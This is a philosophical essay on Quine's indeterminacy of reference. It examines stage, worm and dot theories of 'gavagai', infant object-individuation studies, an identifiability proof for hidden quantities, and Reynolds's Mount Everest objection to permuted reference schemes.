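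Context can also change in the middle of a sentence. Someone who says "Now is not now" can be right if they pause long enough before the last word. Williams could find no principled rule that stops the context from changing during "Something is both exactly 35 years old and millions of years old" and making it true. He recommends admitting that the sentence could be true in an unusual context, and explaining that it sounds false because nothing in it prompts the change. He thinks it sounds acceptable with a prompt, as in "exactly 35 years old as a statue and millions of years old as a lump of clay". A dot theorist can treat "Something is both white all over and mostly black" in the same way, when the something is a dot in the white ear of a black rabbit.

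This defence works less well against Fodor. Williams suggests that "rabbit" applies to a dot when the dot and its positional counterparts make up a rabbit. When the conversation is about ears, an ear dot's counterparts make up only an ear, so "rabbit" doesn't apply to it. No dot is then both a rabbit and an ear in any one context. But in "Something is both a rabbit and an ear", the word "ear" seems like the sort of word that would change the context. Williams accepts that "lump of clay" can do this in a sentence about the statue, so he needs to explain why "ear" can't. He calls this the outstanding challenge to his suggestion.

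A ban on changing context within a sentence would give the wrong result for some ordinary sentences. "The hutch contains one rabbit and two ears" is true of a hutch with one ordinary rabbit in it. The sentence is true under dot theory only if the counterparts make up a rabbit when the speaker says "rabbit" and an ear when the speaker says "ears". The interpreter therefore needs a rule that permits the change of context in this sentence but blocks it in Fodor's.

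Without such a rule, the dot theorist has to accept some strange sentences as true. Suppose someone tugs the white ear of a mostly black rabbit and says that this white ear is also a mostly black rabbit. Williams thinks most people would take the remark as a pun, but according to dot theory it is literally true. The matching sentence for stages is "Something is both a statue and a lump of clay", which hardly anyone minds accepting. Fodor's objection therefore counts against parts but not against stages.

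### How many rabbits were in the hutch?

Stages raise a separate counting problem. If Mopsy spends Tuesday alone in the hutch, infinitely many rabbit stages are there that day. An interpreter who takes "rabbit" to apply to stages, and counts them in the ordinary way, will conclude that "Exactly one rabbit was in the hutch on Tuesday" is false. Worm theory avoids this problem because only one rabbit worm passes through the hutch.

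Williams gives the Quinean answer of reinterpreting the individuating terms. Under the stage reading, two stages count as "the same rabbit" when they are temporal counterparts. All the stages in the hutch on Tuesday are counterparts of one another, so they count as one rabbit.

Sider preferred to keep strict identity as the meaning of "is identical to", although he accepted that counting over a period needs special treatment. Williams offers a test for anyone who hopes to avoid that special treatment. Flopsy is in the hutch early on Tuesday, and then someone takes her out and destroys her. Later that day someone creates Mopsy, who spends a while in the hutch and is then destroyed too. On Wednesday, "There were two rabbits in the hutch during Tuesday" should be true on at least one reading, even though the hutch never held two rabbits at once. Counting by counterparts gives the right answer,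 because no stage of Flopsy is a counterpart of any stage of Mopsy.

Dot theory needs the same adjustment for both places and times. Two dots must count as "the same rabbit" if they belong to one rabbit, whether at the same moment or at different moments. Counting ears requires a narrower relation that holds only between dots in the same ear.

Counting by counterparts gives odd results if a rabbit divides. Suppose Mopsy splits on Tuesday, like an amoeba, into Mopsy-1 and Mopsy-2. A stage of Mopsy-1 is not a counterpart of any stage of Mopsy-2, so at least two rabbits were in the hutch. Whether there was also *exactly one* depends on which of logicians' two definitions of the phrase the interpreter uses. The definitions are equivalent for ordinary identity.

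1. There is at least one rabbit, and there are not at least two.
2. There is at least one rabbit, and every rabbit is the same as it.

By the first definition, the sentence "Exactly one rabbit was in the hutch on Tuesday" is false. By the second it is true, because every rabbit stage in the hutch that day is a counterpart of a stage from before the split. "Exactly two rabbits were in the hutch" is also true by the second definition. The definitions give different results because two things identical to a third are identical to each other, whereas two counterparts of a third stage need not be counterparts of each other. Williams rather likes that both counts are true, which he thinks reflects how confusing it is to count things that divide, though he expects many people to prefer the first definition.

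### Finished actions

Stage theory also needs a repair for verbs that describe a completed action. Williams takes an example from the linguist James McCawley, "John read *War and Peace* yesterday". McCawley concluded that the sentence is about a stretch of time during which John read the whole book. Reading the book at some moment yesterday isn't enough to make the sentence true, because John may not have finished it. Finishing it yesterday isn't enough either, because he may have read only the last page that day.

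In his 2005 thesis, Williams thought that stage theory could handle such sentences if its "times" included stretches of time as well as moments. In *Gavagai again* he decided that this was not enough. In the original version of stage theory, a stage either falls under "reads *War and Peace*" or it doesn't, whatever time we are considering, so there is no way to distinguish reading the book at a moment from reading it over a day. Williams therefore copies the two sorts of predicate from worm theory. "Rabbit" keeps a single set of stages, but "reads *War and Peace*" gets a different set for each moment or stretch of time.

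### What the repairs leave over

Williams concludes that stage theory and worm theory predict the same patterns of assent and dissent except in very unusual contexts, so the case for indeterminacy between whole rabbits and rabbit stages looks strong. Dot theory usually does well, but it gives unexpected results in ordinary cases like Fodor's.

He does not claim that any two of the theories agree on every sentence, and he doesn't think anyone could prove it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, whose early work was the source of dot theory, did claim exact equivalence for his own versions of the stage and dot theories. Williams objects that in those versions "rabbit" may apply to *sets* of stages or parts rather than to individual ones. That would make the agreement less surprising. If different rabbits never have exactly the same parts, replacing each rabbit with the set of all its parts is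 a one-to-one exchange, so a scheme based on it is much closer to a compensated permutation than to Quine's reading.

An agent's choices can differ between two readings only if some sentence has different truth conditions under them. Fodor's sentence is the clearest case. Suppose the agent is certain that there is an ordinary rabbit in the hutch, and is offered a £1 ticket that pays £10 if something in the hutch is both a rabbit and an ear. Under worm theory, the ticket is worthless. Under dot theory, if the context changes mid-sentence, the ticket is certain to pay £10 and the agent should buy it. Anyone who speaks ordinary English will refuse it, so this version of dot theory makes a false prediction. An interpreter can avoid this by adding a rule that blocks the change of context, but then the agent's choice no longer distinguishes the two theories.

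The case of the dividing rabbit is similar. A ticket that pays if exactly one rabbit was in the hutch on Tuesday could be worth more under stage theory than under worm theory only if the agent thinks rabbits might divide and the interpreter uses the second definition of "exactly one". Rabbits don't divide, but amoebae do, so a biologist betting on the number of amoebae in a dish over an afternoon would have to say which definition the bet uses. An interpreter who adopts the first definition avoids the double answer.

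Every repair so far deals with a sentence that somebody thought to test. As Williams says in *The price of inscrutability*, whether two reference schemes give whole sentences the same values is a technical question that a proof could settle. He has the proof for compensated permutations, but for stages and dots he has theories of only a fragment of English, with names, predicates, "not", "and", "some" and expressions for possibilities, times and places. The readings may disagree on further sentences outside that fragment.

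## Would counting, cutting or choosing rabbits separate the readings?

Counting, cutting and choosing all separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part" if the interpreter changes the meaning of "gavagai" but not of "one", "same" and "as many". An interpreter who also changes those individuating terms can make the two readings agree again.

### Three small rabbits or one large one

Suppose someone orders an agent to "bring as many gavagai as you can", and the agent wants only to obey. It can carry either three 1 kg rabbits or one 4 kg rabbit, and its choice depends on what it counts.

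| What the agent counts | Three 1 kg rabbits | One 4 kg rabbit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbits | 3 | 1 | three small |
| kilograms of rabbit | 3 | 4 | one large |
| ears, feet and tails | 21 | 7 | three small |
| separate 100-gram portions | 30 | 40 | one large |
| rabbit parts, where parts of the same rabbit count as one | 3 | 1 | three small |

Weighing the rabbits treats "gavagai" as a word for stuff, like "gold" or "mutton", so "as many" has to mean "as much".

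The agent can't count "undetached rabbit parts" without a rule for what makes one part, because parts overlap. A toe is part of a foot, which is part of a leg. Its choice depends on the rule. An agent that counts ears, feet and tails would choose the three small rabbits, while one that counts 100-gram portions would choose the large one.

Quine counts any combination of particles as an object, so every combination of a rabbit's particles is a part of it. A small rabbit made of *n* particles has 2ⁿ − 1 parts, including the whole rabbit, so three small rabbits have 3 × (2ⁿ − 1). The large rabbit has about four times as many particles as a small one, and therefore about 2⁴ⁿ − 1 parts, vastly more than the three small rabbits combined. If matter divides endlessly, both options contain infinitely many parts, and simple counting gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

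The last row of the table uses the adjusted individuating terms, so the agent brings the three small rabbits, just as it would if "gavagai" meant "rabbit".

If the agent brings the large rabbit instead, "gavagai" may still mean "rabbit". The agent may have understood the order but wanted more meat. Davidson pointed out that an interpreter can assign different meanings to a speaker's words by also assigning the speaker different beliefs, and the same applies to desires. Further offers can narrow the possibilities. If the single rabbit weighs 3 kg, an agent that cares only about weight has no preference, while one that counts rabbits still brings three.

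The same problem arises over time for rabbit stages. Suppose the order is to have as many gavagai as possible in the hutch during the week. The agent can keep one rabbit there for seven days, or three rabbits for one day each. Keeping three is better if the agent counts rabbits, but keeping one is better if it counts rabbit-days, because that gives seven instead of three. If the interpreter counts stages as the same gavagai when they belong to one rabbit's life, keeping three is again the better choice.

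### Removing a foot

As long as every rabbit is intact, each one has two ears, four feet and a tail, so an agent that maximises the number of rabbits also maximises the number of these parts, and vice versa. Once rabbits are cut up, the number of parts no longer determines the number of rabbits.

Suppose a vet amputates a foot from one of the three small rabbits. There are still three rabbits, but the foot is no longer an undetached rabbit part, so the number of ears, feet and tails on the rabbits falls from 21 to 20. The rabbits' total weight also falls slightly.

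Suppose the agent has orders never to reduce the number of gavagai in the hutch, and the vet wants to amputate an injured foot that doesn't threaten the rabbit's life. If "gavagai" means "rabbit", the agent lets the vet operate. If it means "undetached rabbit part" and the agent counts ears, feet and tails separately, the agent stops the vet. If it means "undetached rabbit part" but the agent counts all the parts of the same rabbit as one, the agent lets the vet operate, because each of the three rabbits still has some parts attached.

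An interpreter can also adjust in the other direction. If the agent stops the vet, an interpreter who still thinks "gavagai" means "rabbit" could translate "the number of gavagai" as "the number of parts that the gavagai have". The agent's choice is evidence about the noun and the counting words together, but it doesn't show what each contributes to the meaning of the phrase.

### Quine's adjustment

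Quine called this manoeuvre "compensatorily juggling the translation of numerical identity". He also considered the objection that we can recognise judgements of identity even in a "speechless animal". He replied that we can test what an animal treats as *similar*, for instance by training it to respond to one stimulus and seeing which others produce the same response. Numerical identity differs from similarity because it means being one and the same thing, and pointing can't settle it.

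Quine accepted that we can distinguish the readings once the individuating terms are settled. "Bachelor" and "part of a bachelor" prompt assent in the same situations if we treat each as a one-word sentence, but an English speaker will still reject "All bachelors are parts of bachelors, and vice versa". This test works within English, but a linguist can't use it on an unknown language without first working out how that language expresses "all" and "are".

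The linguist might try to identify "all" from behaviour by taking "All Fs are Gs" to hold when whatever prompts assent to "F" also prompts assent to "G". By this test, all rabbit stages are rabbits, although no brief stage is a whole, lasting rabbit. Quine thought the test comes closer to identifying when the Fs are part of the single scattered object made up of all the Gs.

In his essay "Ontological Relativity", Quine gave an example from a real language. Japanese speakers usually put a classifier between a number and a noun. In *go-tō no ushi*, "five cattle", *go* means "five", *tō* is the classifier for large animals and *ushi* is the noun. A linguist can explain the phrase in two ways:

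- *Tō* belongs with the number. "Five-*tō*" is a special form of "five" for counting large animals, and *ushi* applies to each individual ox or cow.
- *Tō* belongs with the noun. *Ushi* is a word for stuff, like "cattle" in "five head of cattle", and *tō* divides the stuff into single animals.

A farmer who asks for *go-tō no ushi* wants five animals on either account. The accounts differ only over what *ushi* refers to, and Quine held that neither is more correct.

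Even an order without a number need not show what *ushi* refers to. Japanese uses *takusan* for both "many" and "much", so an interpreter who takes *ushi* to refer to stuff might expect *takusan no ushi* to mean a large weight of cattle. If the farmer is happier with three calves than with one heavy bull, the interpreter has made a mistake. The mistake could be about *ushi*, but it could also be the assumption that Japanese speakers measure "much cattle" by weight instead of by the number of animals.

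### Infants and crackers

Infants and monkeys don't have words for an interpreter to retranslate, so their choices might seem to offer cleaner evidence.

Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002), in *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More*, gave infants a choice much like the one between small and large rabbits. An experimenter showed each infant some crackers one at a time and put them into two opaque containers, for example one cracker in one and two in the other. The infant then crawled to one of the containers. The main experiment used 124 infants aged about 10 or 12 months, and each chose only once, so they couldn't learn from earlier trials. The researchers excluded another 46 infants, mostly because those infants didn't choose. In further versions with new infants, the researchers changed the size of the crackers or left them in view.

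| Choice | Infants who chose the larger number |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2, hidden | 26 of 32 |
| 2 or 3, hidden | 26 of 32 |
| 3 or 4, hidden | 13 of 28 |
| 2 or 4, hidden | 8 of 16 |
| 3 or 6, hidden | 6 of 16 |
| 3 or 6, in full view | 13 of 16 |
| 1 huge or 2 small, hidden; the huge one has twice the total area | 4 of 16 |
| 1 large or 2 small, hidden; equal total area | 6 of 16 |

The infants did well only when neither container held more than three crackers. They failed when choosing between three and six hidden crackers, although one side held twice as much food. When the crackers were in full view, most infants chose the six, so they did want more.

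Feigenson and colleagues concluded that infants remember each hidden cracker in a separate "object file", a mental record of one thing, and can keep only about three files for each container. If the infants had remembered only the total amount of cracker, 3 against 6 should have been as easy as 1 against 2, because the ratio is the same. Rhesus macaques had shown a similar pattern with apple slices, choosing correctly up to 3 against 4 but failing with 3 against 8. Feigenson and Carey (2003) likewise treat a limit of about three as the mark of object files.

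But the infants didn't seem to choose by number. When one huge cracker had twice the area of two small ones together, 12 of 16 infants chose the huge one. This is only suggestive, since 16 infants choosing at random would split at least that unevenly about 8 per cent of the time. When the areas were equal, infants showed no clear preference. Feigenson and colleagues think that each file also records the cracker's size, and that infants compare the totals.

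Other experiments had similar results. Feigenson, Carey and Elizabeth Spelke (2002) showed infants the same display until they lost interest, then changed it to see whether they would look longer. When the researchers tested number against the total front surface area of the objects, the infants responded to a change in area but not to a change in number. But infants can respond to number in other conditions. Feigenson, Carey and Hauser cite a finding that six-month-olds distinguish 8 dots from 16 even when other differences between the displays are controlled.

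The cracker results separate how an agent keeps track of things from what it wants more of, a distinction missing from the rabbit order. An infant who picks the huge cracker behaves like the agent that brings the 4 kg rabbit. Yet the limit of three suggests that the infant remembers individual crackers. Choosing by amount is therefore poor evidence that an agent divides the world into stuff or parts.

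In a later version of the crawling task, the experimenter broke a cracker in half while the infant watched. Infants of the same ages, who usually crawled to the larger quantity, no longer did so reliably. Breaking a cracker doesn't change the amount, so an infant tracking only the amount should still have chosen the larger quantity. This suggests that infants rely on objects staying in one piece.

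### A duck, a ball and a screen

In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) asked how infants tell one object from two. An experimenter brings a toy duck out from behind a screen and puts it back, then does the same with a ball. The infant never sees both toys together. The screen then comes down to reveal either two toys or only one. Adults expect two, because a duck doesn't turn into a ball. Twelve-month-olds also seemed to expect two, but 10-month-olds showed no surprise at finding just one.

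The younger infants could keep track of two objects, since they expected two when the objects' positions showed that there had to be two, for instance when both toys were visible at once. Xu and Carey concluded that these infants have the concept of a physical object, a bounded thing that follows a continuous path, but don't yet use narrower concepts such as *duck* to decide how many things there are. Philosophers call a concept a *sortal* if it determines what counts as one thing and what counts as the same thing again.

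Two later studies found the same difference between the ages by other methods. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy*, let infants reach for hidden objects and measured their searching instead of their looking. Xu, Carey and Welch (1999), in *Infants' Ability to Use Object Kind Information for Object Individuation*, showed infants a toy duck on a toy car, or a cup on a shoe. Ten-month-olds treated the pair as two objects only after seeing one move independently of the other, while twelve-month-olds could do so from the kinds of object alone.

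Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, proposed an alternative to Xu and Carey's explanation. They suggested that the task was hard because infants had to compare two events, one with the screen up and another with it down. Infants might do better if they only had to judge whether a single event made sense. But Lin and colleagues (2024) report that even 12-month-olds fail to tell objects apart by features such as size or colour, including features they use in other tasks.

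These results limit the adjustments an interpreter can make. If a 10-month-old sees a rabbit go behind a screen and a fox come out, and expects to find only one animal, the infant can't be counting by "parts of the same rabbit", because the rabbit and the fox share no parts. The interpreter needs a broader relation, such as "parts of the same thing moving along a continuous path". An interpreter who thinks the infant sees whole objects needs the same relation to say when the infant takes two sightings to be of one object.

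### Words for objects and words for stuff

Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological Categories Guide Young Children's Inductions of Word Meaning*, tested Quine's suggestion that children learn to distinguish objects from stuff by learning a language. In three experiments, they taught two-year-olds a new word for an unfamiliar solid object or non-solid substance, then asked what else the word applied to. The children applied it to things that matched the original's shape and number if the original was a solid object, but ignored shape and number if it was a substance. They did this whether or not they had mastered the grammar that separates "a cup" from "some water". Children who hadn't heard a new word didn't show the same pattern.

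Smith, Colunga and Yoshida (2003) describe the same contrast in children aged two and a half to three. Children extend the name of a rigid object to other things of the same shape. If the named thing is hair gel or lotion moulded into a shape, they are more likely to extend the name to things of the same material and colour.

In her doctoral thesis, Soja proposed that a child first guesses that a word for an object names a kind of object. The published version is more specific. In the procedure Bloom quotes in *Possible Names*, a child who thinks the speaker might be talking about a solid object concludes that the word refers to "individual whole objects" of that type.

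The experiments are better evidence that children take a new word to name objects than that they take it to name whole objects. Suppose an experimenter shows a child an oddly shaped pipe fitting and calls it a "blicket". If the child thinks the word means "undetached blicket part", she will still choose another fitting of the same shape, because it is full of undetached blicket parts. Her choice counts against the idea that "blicket" means the metal, but not against the part reading. To test the part reading, the experimenter would have to ask how many blickets there are, and would then need to know what the child means by "how many".

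Researchers also dispute why children choose by shape. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones had argued for closer attention to the perceptual features that guide children's choices. In *Perception, Ontology, and Word Meaning* (1992), Soja and colleagues reply, noting evidence that by age three children extend nouns for objects by shape and adjectives by colour or texture. That evidence shows that grammar affects three-year-olds' choices, but it doesn't explain why grammar made no difference to the two-year-olds.

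### Carey's case against Quine

Quine held that a child first uses nouns without dividing what they refer to into individuals. On this view, "apple" at first works like "water": the child uses it in response to more apple, as it uses "water" in response to more water. The child learns to refer to *an* apple, or to the *same* apple again, while mastering plurals, "another" and other individuating terms.

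Carey (1994), in *Does Learning a Language Require the Child to Reconceptualize the World?*, argues that infants have at least one sortal, *physical object*, before they learn any of this. Hauser and Carey (2003) hold that research has established that infants without language and non-human primates can represent both objects and number.

The evidence against Quine's account of how children learn is strong. An infant who can't yet say "another" may still expect a second toy behind the screen. The limit of three hidden crackers is also hard to explain if infants respond only to the amount of cracker.

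A Quinean can accept all of this and still defend the indeterminacy of reference. According to Feigenson and colleagues, an infant opens one object file for each cracker. The Quinean can say that each file is about an undetached cracker part, and that the infant never opens a second file for a part of the same cracker. On both descriptions, the infant opens two files for two crackers, runs out after three, and crawls to the same container. Since the infant has no words to retranslate, the Quinean retranslates the psychologist's, changing what the psychologist means by saying that the infant represents "one" thing.

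Carey could answer that this rule still relies on the concept of an object, because the infant has to recognise which parts make up a single cracker. Describing the infant's thought in terms of parts then seems to add nothing. This is a reasonable objection to the Quinean description, but it depends on simplicity or on a theory of what infants perceive, since both descriptions predict the same crawling and looking.

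### What interventions can identify

Some mathematics about hidden causes gives a more exact version of the problem. This version is only analogous to Quine's, because it concerns quantities in a model rather than the objects that words refer to.

Suppose a closed hutch contains *r* rabbits and *g* guinea pigs. Each rabbit weighs 2 kg and drinks 300 ml of water a day, and each guinea pig weighs 1 kg and drinks 100 ml. An observer outside can read only the total weight in kilograms and the daily water use in units of 100 ml:

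weight = 2*r* + *g*

water = 3*r* + *g*

The observer could explain the same readings with two other hidden quantities, *u* and *v*:

weight = *u* + *v*

water = *u* + 2*v*

This model fits every reading if *u* is the total number of animals and *v* is the number of rabbits. Adding a rabbit changes only *r* in the first model, but changes both *u* and *v* in the second. So if the observer knows that each addition changes exactly one hidden quantity, the observer can rule out the second model.

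The same reasoning works for any number of hidden quantities.

1. Write the hidden quantities as a list *z* and the readings as a list *x*, with *x* = *Gz*, where *G* is an invertible matrix (one that lets us recover *z* from *x*).
2. For any invertible matrix *M*, a rival model with hidden quantities *z*′ = *Mz* and readings *x* = *GM*⁻¹*z*′ fits all the same readings.
3. Suppose that for each quantity in *z* there is an intervention that changes it and no other, and that every such intervention must also change exactly one quantity in *z*′.
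4. A change in the first quantity of *z* changes *z*′ by a multiple of the first column of *M*, so that column has only one non-zero entry. The same is true of every other column.
5. Because *M* is invertible, these entries must all lie in different rows. *M* can therefore only reorder the quantities and multiply each one by a non-zero number.

The interventions identify the hidden quantities up to relabelling and rescaling, even if the observer doesn't know which quantity each intervention changes. But the proof assumes noise-free readings, a linear relation between quantities and readings, and interventions that change one quantity at a time. In causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to recover hidden causes from data such as images. They have proved results of this form under other assumptions, some of which allow the hidden quantities to affect one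 another.

Relabelling resembles a compensated permutation. If the observer swaps the names of the two quantities and their places in the equations to match, every predicted reading stays the same.

Rescaling resembles counting parts. The observer could replace *r* with the number of rabbit feet, which is 4*r*, and allow half a kilogram for each foot. Adding or removing intact rabbits will never distinguish this model from the original. Amputating one foot will, because the model based on feet predicts that the hutch will become half a kilogram lighter, but its weight will hardly change.

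An observer who wants to keep talking about feet could treat all the feet of one rabbit as a single foot, so that the amputation leaves the total unchanged. The third step of the proof doesn't rule this out, because it relies on knowing when an intervention has changed exactly *one* thing. A defender of *u* and *v* can similarly say that adding a rabbit makes two changes.

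## Can new evidence or a new sensor separate the readings?

New evidence can distinguish the standard scheme from a compensated permutation only if the agent reasons with the map *f*. A new sensor can do so only if the interpreter fails to apply *f* to the words that come with the sensor. Reynolds thinks evidence can do more, and he objects to Quine by considering what a speaker would say after learning that Mount Everest never existed.

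### Fog without the mountain

Quine's argument assumes that all evidence about reference is also evidence about translation, so if two reference schemes lead to translations that fit the evidence equally well, no evidence favours either scheme. Reynolds asks what translation of "London is foggy" the exchanged scheme provides.

In Kirk's example, where *f* takes London to Mount Everest, the exchanged entries for "London" and "is foggy" give this permuted translation:

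*f*⁻¹(*f*(London)) is foggy.

An interpreter who knows how *f* works can shorten this to "London is foggy". The philosopher John Wallace suggested adding the facts about *f* to the theory as an extra axiom, so that the shorter version follows too. But adding an axiom doesn't block any existing derivation. As Reynolds points out, the theory now yields both translations, so Quine needs both to fit the evidence equally well.

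Reynolds argues that new evidence can separate the readings. Suppose *f* maps London to Mount Everest, and a speaker who has convincing evidence that Mount Everest never existed sees fog in London. He will still assent to "London is foggy", but not to "*f*⁻¹(*f*(London)) is foggy", because he now thinks that "*f*(London)" refers to nothing. Since the same stimulations prompt assent to only one of the sentences, Reynolds concludes that the plain translation is better.

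The evidence against the mountain's existence is misleading, since Mount Everest does exist. Reynolds accepts that *f* is a proxy function and that the two sentences have the same truth value. He argues that a speaker can still have good reason to doubt one while accepting the other. Quine's later account of evidence doesn't avoid the problem. *Pursuit of Truth* compares sentences by the perceptual situations that prompt assent to them, which can include the speaker's surroundings as well as events at the sense organs. In some of these situations, the speaker would accept only one of the two sentences.

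### Attempts at repair

Putnam's world-by-world construction is one possible repair. Suppose *f* exchanges London, Mount Everest and the Moon only in worlds that contain all three, and maps everything to itself in every other world. The two translations are then true in exactly the same worlds. Reynolds replies that if he stopped believing in Mount Everest, he would also stop believing that the translations are equivalent, so he would still assent to only one.

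This reply is doubtful. If Mount Everest doesn't exist, *f* maps everything to itself in the actual world. A speaker who remembers the whole definition should therefore conclude that *f*(London) is London, and accept both sentences. Reynolds could answer that someone who thinks "Mount Everest" never named anything can't make sense of "worlds that contain Mount Everest". But that claim about empty names is disputed, and his original objection doesn't depend on it.

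Reynolds describes a similar rule as promising. It defines *f*(London) as Mount Everest if the mountain exists, and as London otherwise. A translator who stopped believing that the mountain exists would then take *f*(London) to be London, and would still accept the permuted translation. Reynolds grants for the sake of argument that something like this might work, and turns to a different objection.

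Another repair maps places to objects that no observation could lead us to doubt. For example, *f* could take London to the number 1, Mount Everest to 2, the Moon to 3, and each natural number *n* to *n* + 3. Reynolds replies that Quine can't treat numbers as beyond doubt, because Quine held that enough unexpected experience could lead us to revise any belief, even a mathematical one. Philosophical argument might also undermine belief in numbers, as Hartry Field's *Science Without Numbers* tries to do. The repair also weakens the conclusion, because it shows only that "London" refers either to London or to something whose existence no experience could properly lead us to doubt, not that it could refer to anything.

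Williams is less impressed by objections of this kind. He considers a situation in which Asa exists but her proxy, Beth, doesn't, so "Asa runs" can be true even though its permuted truth condition fails. This objection no longer applies if an interpreter maps Asa to a number or to the set that contains only Asa. Even the weakened conclusion would be enough for Quine, since it would still be strange if nothing settled whether "London" refers to a city or to the number 1.

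Quine also eliminated names by replacing each one, such as "London", with a predicate that is true of exactly one thing. Reynolds points out that this doesn't help, because someone who doubts that *f*(London) exists will also doubt that the corresponding predicate is true of anything.

### Extra inferences

Reynolds thinks that even if one of these repairs works, the permuted translation allows too many inferences. A speaker will infer from "London is foggy" that something is London and that something is foggy. A speaker will also infer from "*f*⁻¹(*f*(London)) is foggy" that something is *f*(London). The original sentence has no logical link to that extra conclusion, and such links between sentences are Quine's second kind of evidence for a translation.

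Reynolds credits Alexander George with a possible answer, which is that the longer sentence would have these extra consequences even if *f* mapped every object to itself. The two schemes would then assign the same objects, so the extra consequences can't be evidence about reference.

Reynolds agrees that the mismatch doesn't show that anything is wrong with the exchanged scheme. But he thinks it blocks Quine's inference that the schemes are equally good because their translations are. Quine would have to distinguish evidence about reference from evidence about translation, which is hard to combine with his view that evidence bears directly on whole sentences and never on single words. So Reynolds fairly criticizes Quine's argument, but the exchanged scheme could still be as good as the standard one.

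### Permuting the objection

Putnam sometimes answered critics by applying the permutation to their own words. If Reynolds says that the speaker doubts whether Mount Everest exists, a defender of the permutation can reinterpret "Mount Everest" and "exists" in that statement too.

Reynolds answers that Quine was trying to persuade people who hold an ordinary view of reference, so Quine must start from premises they accept. They don't yet accept that a permuted reading is as good as the standard one, but a defender who reinterprets their objection assumes that it is. Reynolds allows that reinterpreting the objection might help someone who only wants to protect the indeterminacy thesis from refutation.

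A claim about choice doesn't need this move. A defender can say in ordinary English that the agent will take the same train under both schemes, and anyone can check whether it does.

### Who uses the map?

Reynolds tests the permuted translation by asking what he himself would say. This is a reasonable test of a translation into one's own language, but it requires the speaker to have beliefs about *f*, and Londoners who talk about fog have none. To see how *f* could affect a choice, we need to distinguish an agent that reasons with *f* from one that an interpreter describes using *f*.

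Suppose an agent has to travel to London. Taking the train is worth 5. Flying is worth 10 if London is clear and 0 if it is foggy, because fog closes the airport. The agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to fog and 0.9 to Mount Everest existing, and treats the two as independent.

Some surveyors then report that they went to look for the mountain and found nothing. The agent thinks the probability of such a report is 0.02 if the mountain exists and 0.9 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Mount Everest exists is now:

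(0.9 × 0.02) / [(0.9 × 0.02) + (0.1 × 0.9)] = 0.018 / 0.108 = 1/6

The report is not evidence about the weather, so the probability of fog is still 0.6. But suppose the agent records its information about fog only in the sentence "*f*⁻¹(*f*(London)) is foggy", and plans as though London is clear whenever that sentence is false. The sentence is true only if both London is foggy and Mount Everest exists.

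| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Mount Everest exists | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| Probability of "London is foggy" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value of flying for an agent that uses this sentence | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of "*f*⁻¹(*f*(London)) is foggy" | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| Value of flying for an agent that uses this sentence | 4.6 | 9 |

Before the report, both agents take the train. Afterwards, the agent that reasons with *f* decides to fly, although it has learned nothing about the weather. So Reynolds's objection identifies a real difference in what this agent chooses. The conditional definition of *f* would prevent the mistake, because the sentence would then be true whenever London is foggy, with or without the mountain.

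Suppose that only an interpreter uses *f*, to describe the ordinary agent. The agent still thinks in terms of "London is foggy" and still gives that sentence a probability of 0.6. The report lowers the agent's confidence in "Mount Everest exists". Under the exchanged scheme, "Mount Everest" refers to the Moon, and "exists" is true of the Moon when Mount Everest exists. The interpreter therefore also says that the probability of this sentence has fallen to 1/6 and expects the agent to take the train.

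The same holds for any evidence. When an agent learns that a sentence *e* is true, Bayes' rule gives any sentence *s* a new probability of prob(*s* and *e*) / prob(*e*). A compensated permutation preserves the truth conditions of *e* and of "*s* and *e*", so it preserves this ratio. However much the agent learns, its sentences will have the same probabilities under both schemes.

If the interpreter keeps one map for all possible situations, "London" refers to the mountain even where the mountain doesn't exist. Williams sees no objection to this in his thesis. After all, "Beethoven" still refers to the composer even though he is dead. The permutation proof would work even if every name referred to something that doesn't actually exist.

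The surveyors might convince the interpreter too. An interpreter who no longer believes in Mount Everest can switch to a compensated permutation that leaves the mountain out, and will still expect the agent to take the train. Kemp adds that *f* can be a mere "virtual function", meaning that the interpreter can paraphrase talk of *f* without committing anyone to the existence of a function.

McGee (2005), in *Inscrutability and its Discontents*, also distinguishes a speaker's own words from other people's. He holds that "When I use 'rabbit,' I refer to rabbits" is true because of what "refer" means, and that we extend this notion of reference to other languages by translating them. On this view, speakers don't need a map such as *f* to say what their own words refer to.

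### A new sensor brings new predicates

A sensor gives an agent new sentences to accept or reject, but the interpreter can reinterpret the new predicates in them too. Suppose an agent gets a radar that shows whether something is more than 8,000 metres high, and calls such things "tall". Mount Everest is tall and London isn't. If "London" refers to Mount Everest, "London is tall" would be true if "is tall" kept its ordinary interpretation. But the interpreter can apply *f* to any new predicate *P*, including this one, as follows.

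1. In a given situation, let *S* be the set of objects that *P* is true of under the standard scheme.
2. Under the exchanged scheme, let *P* be true of exactly the proxies of those objects. Call this set *f*(*S*).
3. A name that refers to *a* under the standard scheme refers to *f*(*a*) under the exchanged scheme. Combining the name with *P* therefore makes a true sentence under the exchanged scheme exactly when *f*(*a*) is in *f*(*S*).
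4. No two objects share a proxy, so *f*(*a*) is in *f*(*S*) exactly when *a* is in *S*. That is also when the sentence is true under the standard scheme.

The same holds for relations and for sentences that combine the new predicate with "not", "and" or "something". Since the proof depends only on which objects *P* is true of, it covers a thermometer or a microphone as well as a radar. In the radar case, "is tall" is now true of the Moon, because the Moon is the proxy of Mount Everest. So "Mount Everest is tall" is true and "London is tall" is false, which matches the radar's readings.

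Many sensor readings contain no name and are more like "That is tall" or "It is foggy here". Williams extends the permutation proof to words whose reference depends on the context. Under the exchanged scheme, when someone points at an object and says "that", the word refers to the object's proxy, so "that" said while poking a ball might refer to the *Titanic*.

A critic might reply that a fog detector in London responds to the air in London, not to anything on Mount Everest. The interpreter can reassign "responds to" as well, although Reynolds would say this won't persuade anyone who doubts the exchange. The causal connection may be a reason to prefer the standard scheme, but it doesn't lead to different choices, because interpreters using either scheme expect the detector to sound when London is foggy.

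### A photograph of London

A sensor can expose a partial permutation. But suppose an agent flying an aircraft has orders to photograph London, and an interpreter reassigns what every word in the agent's language refers to. Under this interpretation, "London" refers to Mount Everest, and "photograph" is true of the agent and Mount Everest when the agent photographs London. The interpreter still correctly expects a picture of London.

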